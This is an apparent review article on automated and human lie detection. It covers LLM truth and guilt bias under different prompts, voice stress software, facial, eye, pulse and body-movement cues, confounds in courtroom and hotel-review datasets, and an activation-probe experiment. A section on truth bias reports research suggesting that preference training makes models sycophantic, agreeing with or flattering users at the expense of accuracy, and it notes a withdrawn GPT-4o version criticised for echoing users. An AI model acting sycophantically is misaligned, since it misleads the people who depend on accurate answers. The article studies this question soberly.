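| Truth-default theory | 17% | 85% | 74% | 51% |
| Details and complications | 49% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Verifiability approach | 75% | 24% | 32% | 50% |

The last column shows that none of these prompts enabled the models to tell liars from honest students. The prompts only changed how often the models answered "lie". Accuracy is a weighted average:

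accuracy = (share of lies × lies caught) + (share of truths × truths recognised)

In these interviews, 84% of the students were honest, so a prompt's score depends mostly on how often it judges honest students correctly, and the most trusting prompt scores highest. If most students had been lying, the ranking of the prompts would have been reversed.

The same arithmetic explains much of an older result. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, reported 12 studies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. The model did best on statements about friends, with 57.7% accuracy, and labelled 71.7% of those statements true. In interrogations about cheating, its bias reversed, and it labelled more than three quarters of the interviewees liars. On a set of interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time, its accuracy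 fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

In one of the studies, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a Michigan State University news article, the model caught 85.8% of the lies but recognised only 19.5% of the truths. The average person's rates, 47% and 61%, look very different, yet the two judges are about equally skilled. Suppose that each judge places every statement on a scale of suspicion, that lies and truths are normally distributed on this scale with the same spread, and that everything above a threshold gets the verdict "lie". We can then work out from the two rates how far the average lie and the average truth are from the threshold, in standard deviations:

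| Judge | Average lie | Average truth | Gap | Accuracy with 50 lies in 100 | Accuracy with 10 lies in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.08 below | 0.28 below | 0.20 | 54% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.07 above | 0.86 above | 0.21 | 53% | 26% |

The model and people are nearly equal in how well they separate lies from truths, but the model's threshold for calling a statement a lie is more than a standard deviation lower. The lower threshold barely affects accuracy when half the statements are lies. When lies are rare, it makes the model less than half as accurate as people.

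An accuracy of 15.9% is lower still. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on lies and on truths, so a model that catches most lies can only score 15.9% if it recognises fewer than 15.9% of the truths. Bias may not fully explain this, because the preprint of the same study describes the model as below chance on these interviews before it mentions the realistic base rate. If that refers to an equal mix of lies and truths, the model labelled honest people as liars slightly more often than it did actual liars.

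The model distrusted interviewees but trusted people talking about their friends. The preprint describes a strong bias towards guilt when the model judged denials of wrongdoing. One possible reason is that in news and fiction, people who deny an accusation under questioning often turn out to be guilty. Neither version of the study tested this explanation against the model's training data.

### Wording, theories and personas

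In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models, now also superseded, the same 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Each model judged every review under three wordings of the question, for a total of 4,800 judgments. The first wording asked neutrally whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The second warned that the text might be deceptive, and the third added that exactly half of the texts were. Six of the models formed three pairs, each from a single company, with one "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and one model that does not.

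| Model | Judged true: neutral | Judged true: warned | Judged true: told half | Accuracy: neutral | Accuracy: warned | Accuracy: told half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 67.0% | 74.5% | 67.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 54.5% | 55.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 69.5% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 58.5% | 55.5% |
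| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 54.0% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

The warning changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's bias from judging statements truthful to judging them lies, and lowered its accuracy by ten points. The same warning raised o3's accuracy by 7.5 points, so there is evidently no single best wording for all models.

GPT-4.1 labelled nearly every review truthful, but it was usually right when it labelled one deceptive. Under the second wording, it labelled only 14 of the 200 reviews deceptive, and we calculate from its accuracy that 12 of those were fake. Its very high threshold for calling a review deceptive hid some ability to tell fake reviews from real ones. Yes-or-no verdicts can lose such information, which is one reason researchers also examine models' internal activations.

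On average, the reasoning models called 59.3% of the reviews true, and the models without reasoning called 71.0% true. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces truth bias but leaves it above the human level. But each average covers only three models, and the human comparison depends on which people are used as the baseline. Averaged over the three wordings, o3 (54.5%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (44.8%) were below the rate for Bond and DePaulo's judges, while R1 (78.7%) raised the reasoning average. R1 also called more reviews true than V3, the DeepSeek model without reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model outside the three pairs, identified only 7% of the fake reviews under the neutral wording.

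Telling a model what to look for can affect bias even more. In the 2026 study, the share of statements judged true ranged from 32.2% under the verifiability approach to 88.1% under truth-default theory, while accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a decision rule but no better information about the statements. Levine, whose theory was one of the seven, did not help build the prompts or calculate the results.

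Their conclusion holds for the cheating interviews but less well for the hotel reviews, half of which were lies. Without retrieved passages, accuracy on the reviews was 72% with the verifiability approach, 71% with details and complications, and 52% with truth-default theory. This fits the finding of Verschuere and colleagues that people do better when they judge only how detailed a statement is. The order changed on the courtroom transcripts, where details and complications scored 56% and a prompt based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that liars leak their emotions scored 64%, although the models had only text to work with. So how much a theory helps a model can depend on the kind of statement.

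Personas seem to matter less. Markowitz and Levine (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge in different roles, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, but the role made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias. Telling a model to judge as an FBI agent does not give it any particular rule for separating lies from truths.

### Examples, training and video

A user can also put labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot use) or fine-tune the model on them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods using models that are now older. The data were 121 courtroom clips, 320 videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked, and 1,600 hotel reviews. The courtroom clips have weak ground truth, because a guilty verdict counted as evidence that the defendant had lied.

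Examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on courtroom transcripts with notes on the speaker's gestures, from 65.3% with no examples to 72.9% with randomly chosen ones. The table shows accuracy on text alone. Its few-shot figures are the best results among several ways of choosing examples, so they slightly overstate how well that method works. RoBERTa is a small, older language model.

| Model and method | Courtroom | Liked or disliked people | Hotel reviews |
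|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1, few-shot | 71.7% | 57.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2, few-shot | 71.7% | 55.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 to 30 points on the hotel reviews but by much less elsewhere, and it slightly lowered Llama's accuracy on the courtroom transcripts. RoBERTa, which has far fewer parameters, beat both fine-tuned models on the other two datasets. Large language models also did slightly worse than simpler classifiers in the meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues.

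The few-shot gains on hotel reviews come partly from the dataset. GPT-4o scored 68.4% with random examples and 74.5% with the examples most similar to the review it was judging. For a fake review, an average of about seven of the ten most similar examples were also fake. A model could therefore do well by copying the most common label among its examples, without learning anything general about lies.

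Adding video and sound did little for the general-purpose models. LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL scored 52.1% and 51.2% on courtroom video alone, without examples. Adding the transcript raised both to about 64%, so most of the useful information was evidently in the words. Notes on gestures improved GPT-4o's few-shot accuracy by about one point but lowered that of Llama and Gemma. The video models also missed much of what was on screen. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one witness as calm, with minimal gestures, although human annotators had recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex hand movements. One likely reason is that these models process few frames. Qwen2-VL's training used two per second, so brief movements can fall between frames.

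Miah and colleagues also asked the models to justify their verdicts, and the reasons resemble textbook advice on lie detection. They analysed 86 hotel reviews where Llama's explanation mentioned specific detail or the lack of it. Llama labelled all 67 reviews that lacked detail deceptive, but 13 were genuine, and it labelled the other 19 truthful, but seven were fake. That is 77% correct, but the same kind of reasoning failed on the descriptions of liked and disliked people. Llama cited vagueness as a sign of lying in 16 of these, and 11 of the 16 speakers were honest. People often talk vaguely about their friends. One honest speaker, for example, had stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason". The model gave its verdict before its explanation, so the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

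### Does training for agreeable conversation cause truth bias?

Early chatbots accepted statements as true more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that people judged 59% to 64% of statements true, while models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled 67% to 99% true, depending on the prompt. Barkett and colleagues suspect a link with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A model with this tendency might also accept whatever text a user pastes in. Barkett and colleagues cite research suggesting that training chatbots on human preferences between answers, as developers partly do, can reward agreeable answers over truthful ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that many people had criticised for echoing users' views.

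Their main evidence is that several models recognised nearly all the truths and missed nearly all the lies. GPT-4.1, for example, recognised 98% of the genuine hotel reviews and caught 16% of the fake ones. This pattern shows a strong truth bias but not its cause. The users in these tests also expressed no opinion about the reviews, so a model that believed a fake review was not agreeing with the user or flattering them.

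Agreeableness alone can't easily explain the variation between models. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together and presumably trained both to be helpful, yet under the neutral wording o3 caught 59% of the fake reviews and o4-mini caught 7%. A general tendency to agree also should not make Gemini 1.5 Flash accuse most of the people in an interrogation, or make Claude 3.7 Sonnet call 71% of reviews fake after a mild warning. Those reversals could still be sycophantic if the models treat a warning or an accusation as a hint about the answer the user wants. That would explain why o4-mini caught 32% of the fake reviews once the prompt stated that half were fake, although a judge with no wish to please the user would also use that information.

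Markowitz and Hancock offer a different explanation, which Barkett and colleagues also report. Models may pick up truth bias in their initial training on human writing, before anyone trains them to be pleasant. Most of what people write is presumably sincere, and readers mostly treat it as sincere.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning counteracts the bias toward answering "true" because the intermediate steps interrupt an automatic response, but R1 and o4-mini are counterexamples. Miah and colleagues also tried having models reason before giving a verdict, but preferred having them explain it afterwards, partly because performance was better.

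Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the same statements to a model before and after its training on human preferences. If the bias is present before that training, agreeableness did not create it. They could also have the user express trust or suspicion about the speaker and measure how much the model's verdicts shift to match. Barkett and colleagues ran neither test, so sycophancy remains a plausible contributor to truth bias, but without direct evidence.

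## Do the voice, the face and the body give lies away to a machine?

A system that judges honesty from a person's voice or face usually infers a state such as stress or mental effort, then infers deception from that state. The second inference is weaker, because honest people can also be nervous or have to think hard.

Researchers disagree about how lying should change behaviour. Li and colleagues, who staged the mock theft with Chinese adults, compared the predictions of three theories, which explain liars' behaviour by emotion, mental effort or self-control. Emotion should make liars touch their own face and body more often. Mental effort should make them do so less, and so should self-control, because liars try to keep still to look honest. Emotion and mental effort should make liars look away more, but self-control should make them look away less. All three can affect the same person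 at once, so almost any result fits one of the theories.

A classifier can learn directly from recordings labelled true or false, without first measuring stress or mental effort. But if lying changes the voice or face only through stress or effort, the classifier will also flag honest people who are stressed or thinking hard.

### Voice stress analysis

All muscles tremble slightly, about 8 to 12 times a second. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* describes a theory that stress changes the frequency of this tremor in the muscles of the vocal tract, and that the change carries over into the voice. Voice stress analysis software is supposed to measure such changes. Most of its makers say it detects the stress of deceiving, not lies as such.

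Researchers in Oklahoma tested two popular voice stress programs on 319 men who had been in the county jail for less than a day. They asked each man about his recent use of five drugs, then checked his answers with a urine test. The men had a real reason to lie, and the test was a better check on the truth than most studies have. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) reports that the programs flagged an average of 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the honest answers. Layered Voice Analysis flagged 21% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer flagged honest answers slightly more often than lies, at 10% and 8%.

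The programs also had a reliability problem, since someone has to interpret the graphs they produce. The full report, *Voice Stress Analysis in a Jail Setting*, found that the readings of experts and novices correlated at only 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the drug.

Layered Voice Analysis also performed badly in a controlled laboratory test, doing no better than chance on recordings of 24 men and 24 women (Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues, 2009, *Stress and Deception in Speech*). Harnsberger and colleagues argue that a lack of stress in a campus laboratory doesn't explain the result. If the speakers had been too relaxed, the device should almost never have raised a false alarm, but false alarms were common.

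The software may still have made people more honest. The researchers told the men in the jail study that a computer program would detect deceptive answers, and only 14% of them lied about recent drug use, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail without the software. But the two surveys questioned different men and the earlier one was four times as long, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

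A device can have this effect without being able to detect lies. In 2008 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, described voice stress analysis as useless. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth* quotes the panel's joke that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper and could convince people just as well that their honesty was being tested.

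### Pitch, pauses and learned speech features

Other researchers measure ordinary properties of speech and use a model to find which of them help detect lies. Columbia University's corpus of deceptive speech, one of the largest, contains about 120 hours of interviews in English with 340 native speakers of English or Mandarin Chinese. Participants interviewed each other in pairs, asking 24 questions about things like a father's job. Each person lied on a random half of the questions and earned money for fooling the interviewer.

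*Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg) found that the maximum pitch and loudness of an answer were higher on average when people lied, but average pitch and loudness did not differ significantly. With more than 7,000 answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. We calculate from the paper's test results that the difference in maximum pitch was at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to classify 52% of answers correctly.

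The cues also differed by sex and native language. When lying, men and native Chinese speakers reached a significantly higher maximum pitch, but women and native English speakers did not. Native Chinese speakers also talked more slowly when lying, which Levitan and colleagues attribute to the extra effort of lying in a second language. Interviewers tended to trust fast speech from every group except native English speakers, although speed was not a significant sign of honesty for speakers as a whole.

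Pauses showed a similar mismatch between what listeners distrust and what indicates lying. In *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, Chen, Levitan and colleagues had 431 people judge 5,340 answers from the same corpus. The listeners were right 49.9% of the time. They correctly distrusted fillers such as "um", which were more common in lies. They also distrusted answers that started slowly, but a delay before answering was not a reliable sign of lying.

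Levitan and colleagues reduced each answer to 384 measurements of pitch, energy, voice quality and similar properties, and trained a model that combines many decision trees on them. The model classified 74.7% of the test answers correctly, while the original interviewers had been right 56.75% of the time.

This result is promising, but it may not apply to strangers. Levitan and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the answers and tested it on the other 20%, and their description does not mention keeping each speaker's answers in only one set. If they split the answers at random, most speakers would have been in both sets. Recognising a speaker would not have helped the model much, because everyone lied about half the time, but it could have learned how particular people sound when they lie, which it could not do with someone it had never heard.

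### The face

The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed with Wallace Friesen, describes expressions as combinations of small movements called action units, such as raising the inner eyebrows. Trained people can score these units by hand, and software can estimate them for every frame of a video. Microexpressions are involuntary expressions that last less than half a second. Ekman argued that they can reveal emotions a person is trying to hide. But a brief look of fear could come from a liar afraid of getting caught or an honest person afraid that nobody will believe them.

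Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021), in *Deception Detection and Remote Physiological Monitoring*, used software to detect microexpressions in interviews with 70 people. An actor dressed like a security official asked each person 24 questions, some about the contents of a suitcase, and the person lied in answer to nine. Those who fooled the actor at least seven times earned double pay. The software found microexpressions at almost the same rate in lies and truths. During their answers, 49% of the participants showed more microexpressions when lying, which is what we would expect if microexpressions were unrelated to lying.

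The software was also bad at finding microexpressions. On two collections of video in which experts had marked them, it scored 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best competing program scored 0.05 and 0.13. Speth and colleagues therefore can't rule out that microexpressions contain some information about lying, but they do show that a system built on the detectors of the time had no useful signal. In *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (The Skeptic, 2026), Richard Glover argues that there is still no compelling evidence that microexpressions work as Ekman described.

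### Eyes and pulse

Eye trackers can measure gaze direction, rapid eye movements and pupil size. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, but also in dim light, so pupil size is hard to interpret unless the lighting is controlled. People make more rapid eye movements when they search their long-term memory. A liar who has to invent an answer may search more, but honest people also search their memory when they answer questions about the past.

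In the same 70 interviews, Speth and colleagues found that 64% of people made more rapid eye movements when giving a false answer than when giving a true one. The difference was too small to be much use. When they classed the answers above each person's median for eye movement as lies and the rest as true, they were right 54.5% of the time.

Cameras can also estimate a person's heart rate from a distance, because skin colour changes very slightly with each heartbeat. Software averages the colour over the face and takes the strongest rhythm in its changes as the pulse. The best method that Speth and colleagues tried was off by about three beats per minute on average, and its readings had a correlation of 0.92 with those of a sensor on the finger.

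But an accurate pulse reading was only a weak guide to lying. A simple threshold on pulse was right 63.4% of the time, about six points better than labelling every answer "honest". That would have been right 57% of the time, because participants told the truth in 12 of the 21 answers that followed three honest warm-up questions. Predictions based on eye movements were right less than 57% of the time.

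The JASON panel reviewed remote measurement in 2008, including radar and laser readings of the heartbeat, thermal images of the skin and eye tracking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of its report, the panel found that most of these methods were unproven for detecting deception and none were mature. Cameras have since become much better at measuring a pulse, but we cannot tell from the pulse why the heart is beating faster.

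### Body movement

Studies of body movement often contradict each other. Some have found that liars move their legs less, and others that they move them more. In *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* (2024), Poppe, van der Zee and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of how researchers had measured movement. They reanalysed recordings of 90 people in motion-capture suits, which tracked 23 joints with strapped-on sensors.

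Each person had two interviews of about two and a half minutes. Honest participants had played a computer game and taken a wallet to the lost-and-found. The others had read about the game without playing it and had taken a five-pound note from the wallet, but they claimed to have done the same as the honest group. Poppe and colleagues computed 335 measures of movement and posture and counted each as a vote on whether the person was lying. They always tested on a person whose data they had left out of training.

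The model was 60% accurate with all the measures and 65% accurate with only those that differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers in the training data. The interviewers were right 52.8% of the time. The model correctly classified 80% of the truths in both tasks, but only 56% of the lies about the game and 44% of those about the wallet. Accuracy was 69% when it was trained on the wallet interviews and tested on the game interviews, and 59% the other way round. So the patterns carried over to a different lie and a new person, although both sets of interviews came from the same experiment.

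No single gesture distinguished liars from truth-tellers. With one second of movement, the model did barely better than guessing, and its accuracy rose as it saw more of the interview. This may explain some of the contradictions. An earlier study that used short stretches of time found changes in the stability of movement but not in its amount, whereas totals over the whole interview showed that liars moved more. The best single measure, a person's maximum score for sitting symmetrically, was right 69% of the time, but that accuracy is partly luck because the measure was the best of 335.

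Ordinary cameras would probably do worse than the suits, because they lose track of body parts that are out of view. When Poppe and colleagues added random errors to imitate poor measurements, accuracy fell steadily, but the selected measures still did better than people even with large errors.

### The courtroom clips

The highest published accuracies come from a very small dataset. In 2015, *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* introduced 121 clips from public court trials, in which 56 people give statements labelled truthful or deceptive. Researchers have used the dataset widely because the lies had serious consequences, unlike those in laboratory games. According to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), the original system reached 60% to 75% accuracy, and facial features were the most useful. Later systems reported much higher accuracy. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara,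 Maul and colleagues, 2022) lists accuracies from video alone of 57% to 100%.

The labels are one reason for doubt. They rest partly on verdicts, so an honest denial by someone wrongly convicted can be labelled a lie. Each label also applies to a whole clip, which may contain both true and false statements.

The small number of speakers is another problem. Camara and colleagues removed clips in which the face was hard to see, leaving 110 clips of 51 people, one of whom appears in 21. The original system was tested on one clip at a time after training on the rest, so when that person was in the test clip, the training data could contain 20 other clips of the same face, voice and courtroom. If most of a speaker's clips have the same label, which is likely when the label is based on a verdict, a model can score well by recognising the speaker or the room.

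The labels are also uneven between men and women. These are the numbers of clips, calculated from the percentages that Camara and colleagues report:

| Speaker | Truthful clips | Deceptive clips |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 24 | 44 |
| Men | 33 | 9 |

A rule that calls every woman a liar and every man honest would be right about 77 of the 110 clips, or 70%. In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya tried this by training a classifier to predict only the speaker's sex, then using that prediction to label the speaker as lying or honest. Camara and colleagues list its accuracy at detecting lies as 64.6%, compared with 57.4% for a classifier Mambreyan and Punskaya built with the same kind of movement features but without predicting sex.

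Studies that tested systems on people who weren't in the training data reported much lower accuracy, such as 65% for body movement (Poppe and colleagues) and 63.4% for pulse (Speth and colleagues). These studies used different data, so repeated speakers can't explain the whole gap. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, though for depression rather than lying. It tested systems that detect depression from speech, with and without the same speakers in the training and test data, and kept the amount of data equal. Accuracy was consistently higher when speakers overlapped and fell substantially on new speakers. When one system could barely identify the speaker, its accuracy on depression was only 62% to 67%.

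A larger courtroom dataset fixes some of these problems, but its labels still come from verdicts. Baldivas, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2025), in *LegalEye*, report 97% accuracy in English, 85% in Spanish and 86% in Tagalog. The English data cover 255 people, roughly one video each, with equal numbers of men and women, so neither repeated speakers nor sex can easily explain the result. When a clip showed someone talking about an unrelated topic after being accused, Baldivas and colleagues labelled it deceptive if the person was later found guilty, because they regard holding a normal conversation while hiding guilt as emotional deception. A system trained on such labels learns to separate people courts convicted from people they cleared, and it could do so from differences in the footage even when nobody in the clip is lying.

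### Do several channels beat the transcript?

The argument for multimodal systems, which combine words, sound and video, is that liars may control what they say better than how they say it. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) points to signs such as hesitation in the voice and eye and head movements, which a transcript mostly leaves out.

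Combining channels should help if each adds new information. Suppose the voice and the face each give 65% accuracy alone, with scores for lies and truths normally distributed and equally spread out. If the two scores are unrelated among lies and among truths, the best combination reaches about 71%. If they correlate 0.5 within each group, it reaches about 67%. In practice the scores may well be related, because the same stress can raise the pitch of the voice, speed up the heart and make a person fidget. An anxious honest person may look suspicious in every channel, and adding channels won't correct that mistake.

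In the interviews by Speth and colleagues, combining pulse with eye movements gave at best 62.6%, slightly less than pulse alone. Results from the Columbia corpus better support the multimodal argument. In *Hybrid Acoustic-Lexical Deep Learning Approach for Deception Detection*, Mendels, Levitan and colleagues split its interviews at pauses and compared models that used words, voice or both. From their reported results, we calculate accuracies of about 59% for words, 64% for voice and 66% for both. Adding voice to the transcript clearly helped here. But half the fragments were no longer than three words, so the text model had very little information, and the description again doesn't mention keeping speakers apart.

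Camara and colleagues list accuracy figures for both video alone and video combined with words and sound in 13 studies of the courtroom clips. The combination was more accurate in ten of them. This shows that adding words and sound to video can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that adding video to words can. In the tests of general-purpose models by Miah and colleagues, the transcript was the more useful part.

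Newer work has not settled the question. Baldivas and colleagues found that combining channels was more accurate than using any single one in their courtroom data. Video was the most useful channel in English and Tagalog, while sound and text were stronger in Spanish. Their labels make it hard to tell whether the extra accuracy comes from signs of lying. Zhang and colleagues train their system to describe evidence such as microexpressions and voice tremor before it gives a verdict. This makes the verdict easier to follow, but similar cues performed poorly in the controlled tests.

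*SVC 2025* (2025) was a competition to build systems that use sound, video and text and work across several datasets. Final results came from 21 teams. The organisers chose this task because earlier research had mostly tested systems within a single dataset and overlooked how much their performance drops on another.

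## What do lie detectors learn from their training data?

Lie detectors do worse on new datasets partly because they can learn differences that have little to do with lying. If the liars in a dataset wrote on a different website from the truth-tellers, a detector can score well by recognising the website, but that won't help it detect lies told in other circumstances.

### Where the hotel reviews came from

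Fine-tuned models score about 90% on a widely used set of 1,600 hotel reviews. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to write 400 fake reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Each worker got a hotel's name and website and had to imagine that a boss in its marketing department wanted a realistic, flattering review. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the researchers chose popular hotels in the hope that few of those reviews were fake. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the 400 fake negative reviews added later also came from Mechanical Turk, and the 400 genuine negative ones came from TripAdvisor and five other websites.

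The fakes were therefore all written by paid workers who had presumably never stayed at the hotel, and the genuine reviews all came from travel sites. This is a confound, a second difference between the groups besides the one researchers want to study. In *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) used smartphone reviews to measure how much such confounds matter. Some participants reviewed phones they owned, either honestly or by giving the opposite of their real opinion. Others wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and star rating, and trained the same kind of classifier on different combinations of these reviews.

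| Differences between fake and genuine reviews | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Honesty and source | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88.1% | 87.8% |

The hotel collection has all three differences, and scores on it are close to those in the last row. The classifier separated participants' reviews from Amazon reviews about equally well whether the participants' reviews were honest or fake. Participants used the words "smartphone" and "camera" more, while Amazon customers used more pronouns and social words, perhaps because they were also writing about deliveries and refunds. Some of the supposedly honest Amazon reviews may have been fake, since sellers have found ways around the verified-purchase label, but that can't explain why the classifier could so easily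 tell where a review came from.

A chatbot that has seen no labelled examples can't learn which website goes with which label. It can still benefit from the fake reviewers having no hotel stay to describe, which may be why prompts about detail worked well on these reviews in Markowitz and Levine's tests. But that advantage disappears if a real guest lies about a real stay. Soldner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a classifier had limited success separating honest reviews from complete inventions, and did no better than chance when people lied about products they knew.

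### Do the patterns carry over to other topics and languages?

For *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a Google language model, on three kinds of statement. Their data consisted of 2,500 opinions on controversial topics, 5,506 accounts of personal experiences and 1,640 descriptions of planned activities. Each person had given five opinions, so the researchers never put the same person's opinions in both the training and the test data. The table shows accuracy for the larger of the two model versions they tried.

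| Tested on | Trained on the same kind | Trained on all three kinds | Trained on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Memories | 80.6% | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| Plans | 71.5% | 72.3% | 55.7% |

The model did little or no better than guessing on an unfamiliar kind of statement. The larger version was generally more accurate on familiar kinds but had no clear advantage on unfamiliar ones.

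A language model trained on all three kinds of statement reached an overall accuracy of 79.3%, which Loconte, Russo and colleagues regard as evidence that such a model can generalise. But the test statements came from the same three collections as the training statements. An opinion about abortion is very different from a plan to take a child swimming, so the model could have learned a separate rule for each kind.

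The cues to lying changed direction between kinds of statement. Concrete words were more common in true plans but also in false opinions, possibly because people who really hold a view discuss abstract arguments for and against it. Liars referred to themselves less in opinions and more in memories and plans. The false memories are also unusual lies. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that the original researchers collected them to compare recollection with imagination. A model trained on them may learn to recognise imagined stories, which wouldn't help it detect false opinions.

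Accuracy can fall even when the topic stays the same. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, a classifier correctly judged whether participants were lying about their weekend plans in more than 80% of cases, but in only 63% in a second experiment with new participants. In both experiments, liars mentioned more people and places than truth-tellers did, the opposite of what the verifiability approach predicts. All the participants had first read a model statement, an example of a good answer, which may have prompted the liars to add such details.

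General-purpose models can also judge something other than honesty. Velutharambath and colleagues examined the reasons large language models gave for their verdicts and found that the models treated factual correctness and personal opinions as signs of honesty, although the data were designed to separate lying from being wrong.

Culture and language cause similar problems. Velutharambath and colleagues review studies in which models trained within one cultural or linguistic community consistently outperformed models trained in another. Speakers in some cultures leave more unsaid, so an account with few details may be normal there. Some languages let speakers drop pronouns, which changes what a low count of "I" means. People using a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts even when honest, so a detector trained on native speakers could mistake them for liars. Some cues may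 still carry over between languages. In one comparison of Italian and English, features related to mental effort followed a similar pattern.

### Why are mostly true stories harder to judge?

Many real lies are false details in an otherwise true story, which researchers call embedded lies. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had 1,042 people write a true account of an event in their lives and a deceptive version of it. The researchers gave most participants a reason to lie, such as claiming more money after a car accident. Participants then marked the false parts of their deceptive version, which made up 32% of its text on average.

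One anonymous writer described driving home with their mother and a dog when another driver ignored a stop sign and hit their car. Both versions included nearly all of these details, but the deceptive one added that the other car was going fast and that the mother had badly hurt her leg.

The best model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, classified 64% of the accounts correctly, and one based on word categories classified 58% correctly. Loconte and Kleinberg also tested the FLAN-T5 detector that had scored 79% on the three earlier collections. It classified 56% of the accounts correctly and detected only 35% of the deceptive ones.

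Cues to lying are weaker when an account mixes lies with true material. Suppose that completely invented accounts contain fewer checkable details than true ones, with a difference (g) of 0.49 standard deviations, and that the cue is measured as a share of all words. If only 32% of an account is invented, the difference shrinks to about 0.16. By the formula Φ(g/2), accuracy from this cue alone falls from 60% to 53%. The actual drop may be larger, because liars can also use details from real experiences in the false parts. Participants said that more than a third of their embedded lies came directly from their own past experience, and another third from imagination. The Llama model did better on accounts with more lies. Those it classified correctly contained an average of 5.3 lies, compared with 4.4 in those it got wrong.

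Honest accounts can also contain falsehoods. In an earlier study that Loconte and Kleinberg describe, people wrote about their friends and then marked what was false. They marked 37% of the content in the deceptive texts, but also 29% in the supposedly truthful ones. Loconte and Kleinberg suspect that the study's design partly explains this. If the figures are even roughly right, though, labelling a whole text "true" or "false" leaves out most of what a classifier would need to learn.

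### A probe that seemed to detect lies

In August 2026, the author of the blog Philosophy Bear reported unusually high accuracy on a database that avoids some of these problems. The Miami University Deception Detection Database contains videos of 80 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each chose someone they liked and someone they disliked, then described both honestly and both dishonestly:

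| What the speaker claims | Real feeling | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the first person | Liking | Yes |
| Dislikes the first person | Liking | No |
| Likes the second person | Dislike | No |
| Dislikes the second person | Dislike | Yes |

The blogger used only the transcripts and excluded two statements by a man whose data contained a copying error. That left 318 statements, or 159 pairs in which the same speaker makes the same kind of claim once honestly and once dishonestly.

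The experiment used Ministral-3-8B, a small base model, meaning one trained to continue text but not to hold conversations. The blogger ran each transcript through the model and averaged its middle-layer activations over the text, which gave 4,096 numbers per statement. The probe consists of two logistic regressions trained to predict honesty from those numbers, one for claims of liking and one for claims of dislike. The blogger trained them on seven eighths of the speakers, tested them on the rest, and repeated this until every speaker had been in a test group.

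| Method | One statement | Which of two is the lie? | Two, plus the speaker's other two with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watching the videos | 51.8% | | |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, asked directly | | 69.2% | |
| Word frequencies | 67.3% | 76.7% | 85.4% |
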